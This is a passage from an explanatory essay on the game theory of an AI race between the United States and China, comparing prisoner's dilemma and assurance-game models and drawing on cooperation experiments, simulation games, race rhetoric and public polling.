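Suppose two evenly matched countries each make that choice. If both hold back, each gets 60 and there is no catastrophe. If only one races, it wins, which is worth 100 to it, and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50. Those figures leave out the risk of a catastrophe, which is worth −200 to both. Let *p*₁ be the chance of catastrophe if one country races and *p*₂ the chance if both do. The expected values are then:

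- racing alone: 100 − 300*p*₁
- holding back alone: −200*p*₁
- racing together: 50 − 250*p*₂

With a 5 percent risk if one races and 10 percent if both do, a country can expect the following.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It holds back** | 60 | −10 |
| **It races** | 85 | 25 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better in both columns, so both countries race and get 25 each when they could have had 60.

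Now raise the risks to 20 and 30 percent.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It holds back** | 60 | −40 |
| **It races** | 40 | −25 |

A country that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back, since that yields 60 and racing yields 40. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too. This is an assurance game, so the countries can end up at 60 by both holding back or at −25 by both racing, depending on what they believe about each other.

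Finally, leave the risk from one racer at 20 percent and raise the risk from two to 40 percent.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It holds back** | 60 | −40 |
| **It races** | 40 | −50 |

Each country now does better to hold back even if its rival is racing, because joining in would double the chance of catastrophe. Neither country needs an agreement to hold back, although each would still gain from persuading a reckless rival to stop.

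Two comparisons determine which game the countries are playing. Racing is the better choice against a restrained rival only if *p*₁ is below 13.3 percent, and against a racing rival only if *p*₂ is below 20 percent plus four-fifths of *p*₁, which comes to 36 percent in the last two tables. The first comparison depends on the total danger, and the second on the danger that a second racer adds. If one racer is fairly safe but two are not (say, *p*₁ is 5 percent and *p*₂ is 30 percent), the result is a game of chicken, in which each country wants to race only if the other doesn't.

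### Which game are AI rivals playing?

People who argue that "if we don't build it, they will" are assuming the payoffs in the first table. In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace objected that people had called AI an arms race without checking whether it had the payoffs of one. If the AI is likely to destroy whoever builds it, there is no advantage in building it first.

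*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a later forum post, makes a similar case by separating the building of nuclear weapons from their use. Suppose building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that has them first can take 2 from its rival. A country that builds alone gains 1, and its rival loses 2. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. Building is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both would be better off if neither built, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is an assurance game, because when each side can destroy the other, and given a few other assumptions, both prefer peace as long as they trust the other to keep it. On this view, the argument for racing assumes that building superintelligence is like stockpiling nuclear weapons, but it may be more like using them.

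In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for the same conclusion from the premises of people who want to race. These premises are that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers before the project was finished. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, they would hold so much power at home that democracy might not survive. A country would have to avoid all three dangers to gain anything from winning. Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game.

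The argument is strong against anyone who stresses the military advantage of winning the race and ignores the dangers that come with it. But it shows how bad losing control would be more convincingly than how likely it is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on the likelihood. In the example above, the race is an assurance game only if a single racer would create at least a 13.3 percent chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts the combined risk of war and loss of control at 5 percent could accept their premises and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument about war is stronger, because the fear of a preventive attack follows directly from the military advantage that the case for racing assumes.

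Boris Babic and Brian Wong wrote in Fortune (2026) that competition between the United States and China over AI looks more like a stag hunt (an assurance game) than a race. One benefit of cooperation would be preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the other's threat. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In an assurance game, restraint is rational only for a state that expects its rival to hold back too.

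A country's expectations about its rival therefore matter as much as the payoffs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right and the game is an assurance game, an American government that races because it fears China could start the self-fulfilling race that Carlsmith described.

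Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, allow for both games. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. Two countries either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The first to reach it gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a cost *c* if either accelerated. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

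(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game if the left side is smaller than *c*. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. For instance, if being first is worth 100 more than being second, and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, accelerating is worth 30. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if they put the shared cost below 30.

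In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, because the countries incur *c* in full as soon as one of them accelerates, and a second racer does no further damage. That assumption excludes the last of the three tables above, in which two racers are much more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations.

They also extend the race over many rounds, any of which could bring AGI. Until it arrives, the countries earn something from the weaker AI they already have. Suppose that when AGI arrives, accelerating gives a country a benefit of 30 and a loss of 10 from added risk, for a net gain of 20, and that each country must choose one pace and keep it throughout. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, joint restraint is stable only when it earns a country at least 20 more per round than accelerating while the others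 hold back. If the chance is 10 percent, about 2.2 more per round is enough. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far off. But if accelerating also earns more in the meantime, as it may for a company whose newest model brings in most of its revenue, the waiting period gives no reason for restraint.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, begins with a harsher prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but the best policy for each is to sabotage the other. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes an existential risk that builds up over time.

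### Leaders who doubt the danger

A good reply to Grace is that governments act on the risk they believe in. If the United States and China both think the benefits of coming first outweigh the risks, then, as Abraham and her coauthors put it, they are effectively locked in a prisoner's dilemma. This would be so even if the true risk were high enough to make racing foolish. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* likewise proposes that the kind of game two rivals play depends on how they perceive the benefits and harms.

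Two governments can end up racing even if they disagree about the risks. Suppose a confident government accepts the first table's risks of 5 and 10 percent, and a worried one accepts the second table's 20 and 30 percent. The confident government will race whatever its rival does. The worried government knows this, so it races too, because it values racing at −25 and holding back alone at −40. Both would prefer an agreement, which each values at 60. The worried government would keep the agreement as long as its rival did, but the confident one would gain by cheating, so at least the confident side would need to face inspections and penalties.

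Convincing one side of the danger doesn't necessarily bring a treaty closer. If the worried government believes in the 20 and 40 percent risks of the last table, it will hold back even while its rival races, which weakens its position. The confident government then expects 85 from racing alone and 60 from a treaty, so it has no reason to sign one. The worried government could threaten to race unless its rival stops, but the rival may not believe the threat, because the worried government expects racing to leave it worse off.

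The reply to Grace is limited, because a leader who sees no danger is in a prisoner's dilemma only if joint restraint is better than an even race for some other reason, such as saving money. In the example, joint restraint is worth 60 and an even race without risk is worth 50. If the leader valued joint restraint at 40, thinking it would only delay cures and economic growth, the leader would gain nothing from a treaty. Carlsmith thought this situation worse than either game.

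### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked how bad a state must think a loss of control would be before it would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. In their model, two states either race or pause. There is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. Each state values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe at −*C*. Unlike Armstrong and his coauthors, they allow catastrophe to be worse than losing to the most hated rival.

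For two equally capable states, their formulas give these minimum values of *C*.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes all, small leads matter a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, small leads matter less | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, small leads matter a lot | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, the states race if both put *C* below 1.6, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game ("Trust"), and above 8.9 both pause without needing any assurance ("Safe Harmony"). In the numerical example with two countries, the gap between losing and catastrophe was twice the gap between winning and losing, so *C* would be 2 and the states would be in an assurance game. Smaller prizes and less decisive races both make a pause easier, which fits the earlier results about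 enmity and decisiveness.

When one state is well ahead, a fourth situation, called "Subversion", can arise, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the winner takes all, small leads matter a lot, *C* is 2, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. If the leader pauses, the laggard does best to race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Pausing is still the leader's best choice, because it remains more likely than not to win and removes the danger from its own system. Slowing down alone can therefore be rational for a leader that fears that danger enough, even though the laggard takes advantage of it.

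The "moratorium" in the model is only a delay. When both states pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence and win, with no risk of catastrophe. The model therefore supports a delay that makes the technology completely safe, which is much more attractive than a long prohibition that may never lead to a safe system. Roussel and his coauthors also say that they are modeling uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations someone always builds it, and the uncertainty only makes a lead matter less.

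The KU Leuven group argues that perceived danger is rising and that a selfish moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence includes expert statements, a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, the AI safety summits and the new government safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but it doesn't measure whether a government thinks a catastrophe is 1.6 times as important as winning or only 0.6 times, and a government can open a safety institute while it races. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the group's plainer account of the argument, is more careful and treats whether the conditions hold today as a separate question.

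### Where the payoffs come from

A model's payoffs are assumptions, so its results can't show that they are right. In the first table, with risks of 5 and 10 percent, changing only the value of a catastrophe changes the game. At −200 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. At −800 they are in an assurance game, and at −1,000 each should hold back whatever the other does. Two analysts who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about which game the countries are in because only one of them counts the loss of future generations.

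It is also unclear whose payoffs a model should use. Most of these models treat a country as a single player. Roussel and his coauthors point out that an American president has to win elections every four years, and that short-term choices that help a party stay in power may be bad for the country in the long run. A company's investors, executives and employees may rank the outcomes differently. If the people who decide would receive much of the gain from racing but little of the gain from restraint, a model that uses national payoffs will predict more caution than the country shows.

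Surveys can supply some of the probabilities, but not quite the ones the models need. Roussel and his coauthors base their 15 percent partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those researchers were estimating the risk from advanced AI in general, but the choice between racing and holding back depends on how much of that risk restraint would remove. The model assumes that a pause removes all of it.

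That assumption makes a large difference. In the second table, with risks of 20 and 30 percent, holding back together was worth 60 because it carried no danger. If a slower, more careful project still had a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, holding back together would be worth 34, less than the 40 a country could expect from racing while its rival held back. The assurance game would then become a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone would no longer be enough to prevent a race.

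## How people behave in experiments and simulation games

People don't always choose what a formal model predicts. Laboratory experiments test the predictions by having volunteers play for real money in games with the payoffs of a multipolar trap. Simulation games put people in the roles of governments and companies and let them invent their own moves.

### Playing out an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

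Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, anything from a treaty to a naval blockade, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep those choices secret.

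Most games turned into races. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other, and in most games governments joined in by backing companies. The companies spent a lot of time telling governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait, but no team delayed because of safety concerns. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, which is the danger Katzke and Futerman warned about.

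Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator could then secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and cheating was harder if the players had worked more on verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated.

Talks in the last turns usually failed to produce terms that both governments accepted. The facilitators think the best chance of a good ending came when players recognized the danger early, built trust over years and then agreed on a treaty with strict verification. Cooperation also usually required governments to take control of their companies or form partnerships with them. Full nationalization was easier in China, and partnerships in the United States. The facilitators came to believe that a treaty must guarantee each government's autonomy after the other has the technology, because a government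 that fears for its survival has a reason to attack.

In the simulation games, trust and agreements usually suffered when an American election replaced a Democratic president with a Republican, although this depended on how the players portrayed the new president. The facilitators noticed that even Americans were bad at switching from one party's role to the other's.

The games are weak evidence about how a real race would end. Dice typically decide whether the finished AI is safe, even if every team has kept an agreement to wait. The facilitators judge whether unusual moves succeed, and they designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act. They also helped write the paper. They filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games, and they used words like "usually" instead of counts to describe how often things happened.

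The players' choices are more informative than the endings. People who knew about the risks of AI still deployed it, which is striking, but a player who gambles in the final turn can lose only a game. Most players came from the United States and Europe, so their portrayal of China as at least as careful as the United States shows how they imagine the Chinese government, which might act quite differently.

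### Talk and penalties

In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player has no reason to keep a promise that nobody enforces. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people keep such promises anyway. Players divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one that paid less per token the more the group put into it. As on the lake, each player gained by using the shared resource more, while the others bore most of the damage. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, some could penalize one another, and some could talk once and then use penalties.

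Talk can be very effective, but how well it works depends on how much damage players can do. According to Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, groups with few tokens to invest reached nearly 100 percent of the best possible return on the shared resource, while groups with more tokens reached about 60 percent. A player with more tokens can take more by breaking a promise. In a later experiment by Ostrom and researchers at Arizona State and Indiana universities, players steered avatars around a screen to collect tokens. Talk again worked better than fines, according to the news release *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

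Penalties can work without communication between players. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each round, players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to contribute to a common project. Every contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them. Each player would finish the round with 32 tokens if everyone gave everything, and with 20 if nobody gave anything. A player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything would finish with 44, and the others would get 24.

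The students played ten rounds like this and another ten in which they could also pay to reduce one another's earnings. The first penalty point cost one token and removed 10 percent of the target's earnings from that round, and additional points cost progressively more. The penalty option made a large difference, although standard theory predicts none, because a purely selfish player would never pay for a penalty when the game was about to end or the group was about to change. The table shows average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens.

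| | Without penalties | With penalties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New group in each round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points on average, enough to cut their earnings by about two-thirds. Contributions jumped as soon as penalties became available and dropped as soon as they were gone, so the threat alone accounted for much of the increase. But two of the ten groups that stayed together ended with average contributions of only 10.5 and 13.5 tokens.

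The fish farmers' threat to pollute if anyone else did was hard to believe because carrying it out would have cost them so much. The students did carry out costly threats, even against people they were unlikely to meet again. But the experiment made this easy, because everyone saw exactly what each of the others had contributed, nobody could resist a penalty, and the person penalized never learned who had imposed it and so couldn't retaliate. A government that wanted to punish a rival for a hidden AI project would have none of these advantages.

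### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the experiments described so far, every contribution helped a little. A catastrophe may instead have a threshold, with little harm below it and enormous harm above it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in Magdeburg, divided into groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips that cost 10 cents each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each player in the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before deciding, each player proposed a group target and made a pledge, neither of which was binding.

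Some groups knew both the loss and the threshold before contributing. For others, a computerized wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips) or both after the players had contributed. Ten groups played under each condition.

| What the players didn't know | Groups that avoided the catastrophe | Average pledge per player | Average contribution per player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
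| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 14.7 chips | 15.1 chips |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 14.4 chips | 15.6 chips |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 15.8 chips | 7.7 chips |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 15.5 chips | 8.0 chips |

The payoffs explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is 150 and a player expects the other nine to contribute 15 chips each. Contributing 15 as well costs the player €6, while holding back one chip would save €1 but lose €15. If the others contribute nothing, no single player can reach the threshold, so there is no point in contributing. This is an assurance game, and the pledges assured players that the others would contribute.

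If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the group does best by contributing 200, which guarantees safety. But once the group has reached 100, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Including the usual 5 cents, a player who contributes a chip that cost €1 gets back 20 cents, while the ten players together get €2, so the uncertainty turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

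Players pledged about as much whether or not they knew the threshold, but they were much less likely to keep their pledges when they did not know it. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When it was unknown, 82 percent contributed less than they had pledged, or 75 percent if the loss was also uncertain. Even with a known threshold, one player's cheating could make a group fail. In each of the two groups that failed with full information, one player had contributed far less than promised.

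Nobody knows which level of AI capability would be dangerous, so AI developers are closer to the groups that failed. Suppose that a company gains 3 by moving ahead of its rival, that each company would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and that the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next 100 steps in capability. The first step has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the expected loss is 2, less than the gain of 3, and a company has reason to take it. When the rival catches up, the gain disappears, but both companies have run the risk. If they knew that the danger began at step 40, neither would take that step for a gain of 3. In this way, companies could reach serious danger by taking steps that each look worthwhile.

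The comparison with AI is imperfect because the experiment added up everyone's contributions. If a single reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, extra care by the others won't make up for it. Nor does the success of the groups that didn't know the size of the loss show that disagreement about the danger is harmless. Their smallest possible loss was €10, more than the €6 it cost to contribute 15 chips, but a government that thinks advanced AI is safe wouldn't expect a loss that made contributing worthwhile.

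A smaller amount of uncertainty may be manageable. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the possible thresholds span less than about 16 chips. In a follow-up paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that collective action would succeed when uncertainty was below such a dividing line and fail when it was above, and they found that behavior changed sharply around the line. Safety research could therefore help an agreement by narrowing the range of capabilities at which serious danger might begin, even if it didn't make any system safer. However, narrowing the range modestly might achieve nothing if it was still too wide.

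An unknown threshold is better for cooperation than none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. AI developers don't have agreed odds for where a threshold lies, and it is less clear how much that matters. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that groups did better in some studies when they knew the probability of each possible threshold, while other studies found no significant effect.

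An agreement could create a known threshold by setting its own limit, for example on the compute used to train a model. But slightly exceeding that limit wouldn't by itself cause a catastrophe, so the agreement would have to penalize it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that make joining worthwhile once enough others join, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with nonmembers. Members of an AI agreement might refuse to sell advanced chips to nonmembers.

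### How much goodwill is enough

Nintil's reply to Alexander objects that multipolar traps assume people are wholly selfish. It adds that real prisoners often cooperate when researchers give them the prisoner's dilemma, and that most dilemmas in ordinary life repeat, which gives people more reason to cooperate.

The experiments support the first half of this objection. Selfish players would have contributed nothing when the threshold was unknown, but the average player gave about eight chips. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid to punish strangers. Fehr and the economist Klaus Schmidt surveyed 12 earlier experiments without penalties, in which players began by contributing an average of 40 to 60 percent of what they had.

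That generosity faded, and by the final round of those experiments 73 percent of the 1,042 players contributed nothing. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) traces the decline to people who are willing to cooperate if others do but want to contribute a little less than the others. When many people behave this way, contributions keep falling even though few of them set out to exploit anyone.

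In the longer working paper behind their article, Fehr and Gächter (1999) describe a theory of fairness that can explain both results. Fair-minded people dislike being exploited, so without penalties a selfish minority can lead a fair-minded majority to stop contributing. When players can penalize each other, even a fair-minded minority can keep everyone cooperating. The rules mattered more than the kind of people who played, since the same students contributed almost nothing without penalties and most of their tokens with them.

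The threshold experiment gives a rough idea of people's goodwill. When the group is well short of 100 chips, contributing a cheap chip leaves a player 5 cents worse off and gives the other nine 45 cents in total, so it is worth doing for someone who values another player's euro at 11 cents or more. Past 100, an expensive chip leaves its buyer 80 cents worse off and the others €1.80 better off in expectation, so the buyer would have to value another player's euro at 44 cents or more. Someone between those two levels would contribute the ten cheap chips and stop, and between 36 and 39 percent of the players who didn't know the threshold contributed exactly ten. They had some goodwill, but far too little to prevent the catastrophe. If slowing down means losing much of its revenue or its lead, an AI company faces a choice more like buying an expensive chip than a cheap one.

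Nintil's solution for the fish farms is a contract that takes effect only if all the farmers sign it, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. The condition protects each farmer from being the only one to pay for a filter. A treaty could copy it by requiring a minimum set of countries to ratify before it applies to any of them, but the court is harder to copy between states. Nintil also leaves the problem of a badly designed superintelligence unsolved.

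### From students to governments

An experimenter sets the payoffs and explains them to everyone, so the results can't show which game the United States and China are playing. The stakes were also small. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment earned an average of about $32 for two hours. People might be less generous with billions of dollars, or more cautious if they could lose their lives.

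Students also play for themselves, while presidents and chief executives decide on behalf of others. A person who would give some of her own money to strangers may think it wrong to give up her country's security or her shareholders' profits. Recruiting people other than students doesn't remove this difference. Velez, Murphy and Stranlund (2006), in *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources*, ran a shared-resource game in fishing communities in three regions of Colombia. The players knew such problems from their own work but still decided only for themselves.

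Some of the findings are therefore more likely than others to apply to governments and companies. The effect of an unknown threshold is one of these, because even purely self-interested players, moved by neither kindness nor anger, would be expected to cooperate successfully when they know the threshold and fail when they don't. Costly punishment is less certain to apply, since in the laboratory it depended on people's willingness to lose money to punish someone unfair. Angry voters may push a government to do the same, but its officials may decide that trade with the offender is worth more than punishing it.

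Only a few countries and companies can build frontier AI, which may favor an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg reviewed earlier experiments and found that talk works best face to face in small groups. They also found that talk is much less reliable in games where players gain by breaking their word than in games where they only need to coordinate, so summits would help most if the rivals are already in an assurance game.

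The wording of a game may also affect how people play it, since other experiments have found that changing only a game's name can change players' behavior. The students in Zurich assigned "points" to one another and the students in Magdeburg contributed to a "joint project", with no mention of punishment or climate change, whereas players of Intelligence Rising knew from the start that they were competing to develop AI.

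## Whether talk of a race changes behaviour

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American college students and Israeli pilots play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Some players heard it called the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game, although the payoffs were identical. About two-thirds of the American students cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game. If players pair up at random at those rates, both cooperate in about four out of nine pairs in the Community Game and one out of nine in the Wall Street Game. People who predicted the players' moves greatly underestimated the effect of the name. A player's reputation didn't help to tell cooperators from defectors.

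Some critics think something similar is happening with AI, and that people who describe its development as a race or a trap help to create one. The experiment shows that wording can change behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same, but it is weak evidence about governments. The players had little to go on except the name, and they may have read it as a hint about how the other player would behave or what conduct was appropriate. A government has intelligence agencies, a long history with its rival and far more to lose. The experimenters also chose the names themselves, whereas much of the talk about an AI race comes from people who may already have decided to race, so finding that countries that talk about racing also race wouldn't show whether the talk or the racing came first.

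### How talk could start a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018): race rhetoric, an actual race, and victory. Rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing. An actual race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and may make conflict more likely. Hagendorff cites their paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and argues that a race, whether real or only talked about, makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. Victory is dangerous because of the power it could give the winner. Rendall and colleagues, for example, warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States.

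Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the rhetoric of a race reflected real changes, including competition between companies for scarce researchers and China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

Talk of a race could start a real one by changing what a country expects its rival to do. In Carlsmith's example, a country should hold back only if it is more than 46 percent sure that its rival will too. If talk of a race lowered its confidence from 50 to 40 percent, it would start racing, even if the talk was false. A fall from 90 to 60 percent would not change its decision.

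Talk can also change how bad losing seems. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If such claims persuaded the same country to value a rival-led world half as much as before, the confidence it needed would rise to 76 percent. Neither change would matter to a purely self-interested government in a prisoner's dilemma played once, so the criticism is most serious if the United States and China are in an assurance game.

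People also use "race" and "trap" in messages that would have opposite effects. Saying that China will race whatever America does gives Americans a reason to race, while saying that China would stop if America did gives them a reason to negotiate. The criticism applies much better to the first message than to the case for a treaty, unless listeners remember only that there is a race.

### Who tells the story of a race

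Ó hÉigeartaigh later reached a stronger conclusion in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he found that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of this story.

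The argument depends on comparing what Americans say about China with what China says and does. In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set American warnings about Chinese AGI against China's plans to spread existing AI through its economy. They conclude that China is not currently racing to AGI, and that the race under way is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that countries have started such a race, though they note that some people seem to believe they have.

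If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American companies may still be caught in a trap, but the race would be with each other rather than with China. The US government has the authority to bind all of these companies but has no such authority over China. By presenting the competition as mainly international, the companies make the problem look like one that no existing government can solve.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three coauthors have also traced how American technology companies used talk of a race, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on that work. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm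 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including in every policy proposal.

Politicians of both parties use similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America must beat China and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China". The paper argues that the idea of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home.

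These records establish who made the argument and which policies they wanted. It is harder to show that the argument changed anyone's decision, because governments have used it to support opposite policies. The Biden administration wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that China would not reach AGI first. David Sacks, then Trump's White House AI adviser, argued that America would win if the world, including China, ran on American technology. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that Biden had also ordered AI companies to meet basic safety reporting requirements, so fear of losing to China did not rule out regulation.

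Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. David Sacks defended the decision by pointing to R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and saying that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, so the model's release looks more like a justification for the decision than its cause. Talk of a race may still have made the decision easier to defend. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

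The most direct evidence of an effect on China is also an anecdote. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration released its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant there said that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the effect one would expect from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. However, it is one participant's judgment about how hard it had become to argue for guardrails, not about whether Chinese policy changed.

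Talk of a race can make cooperation politically risky in the United States as well. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, an industry-funded advocacy group accused lawmakers like him of "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such rhetoric evidently did not rule out diplomacy, since the Wall Street Journal reported the following week that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI.

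### What the public wants

Most Americans do not think AI needs to move faster, despite years of warnings about China. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) chose "too quickly".

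Earlier polls found much the same. In February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In early May, YouGov (2026) found 71 and 2 percent. The differences between these polls are not good evidence that opinion changed over the year, since the pollsters offered different answer options. Pew, for instance, let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did.

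Americans also seem to care more about controlling AI than about competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly less than half said the same about competing with China. Trump, by contrast, has opposed slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

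But none of these answers shows whether the public thinks the country is in a trap. A person can believe AI is moving too fast and still not want America to slow down alone. People rated the two goals separately, so their answers don't show which one they would give up for the other, and AP-NORC reports no question that distinguishes slowing alone from slowing if China does too. A poll could test this with three questions.

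| How the respondent sees the situation | Is it better for both to slow down than for both to race? | Should America slow down if China does? | Should America slow down if China doesn't? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No | No |
| Assurance game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restraint is best regardless | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restraint is not worth having | No | No | No |

Comparing answers to the last two questions would show whether people's support for restraint depends on what China does. The first question is needed to distinguish respondents who want a treaty but would cheat on it from those who don't want one. The wording would have to make clear that America could verify China's restraint, or some people would answer "no" to the second question only because they doubted that China was restraining itself.

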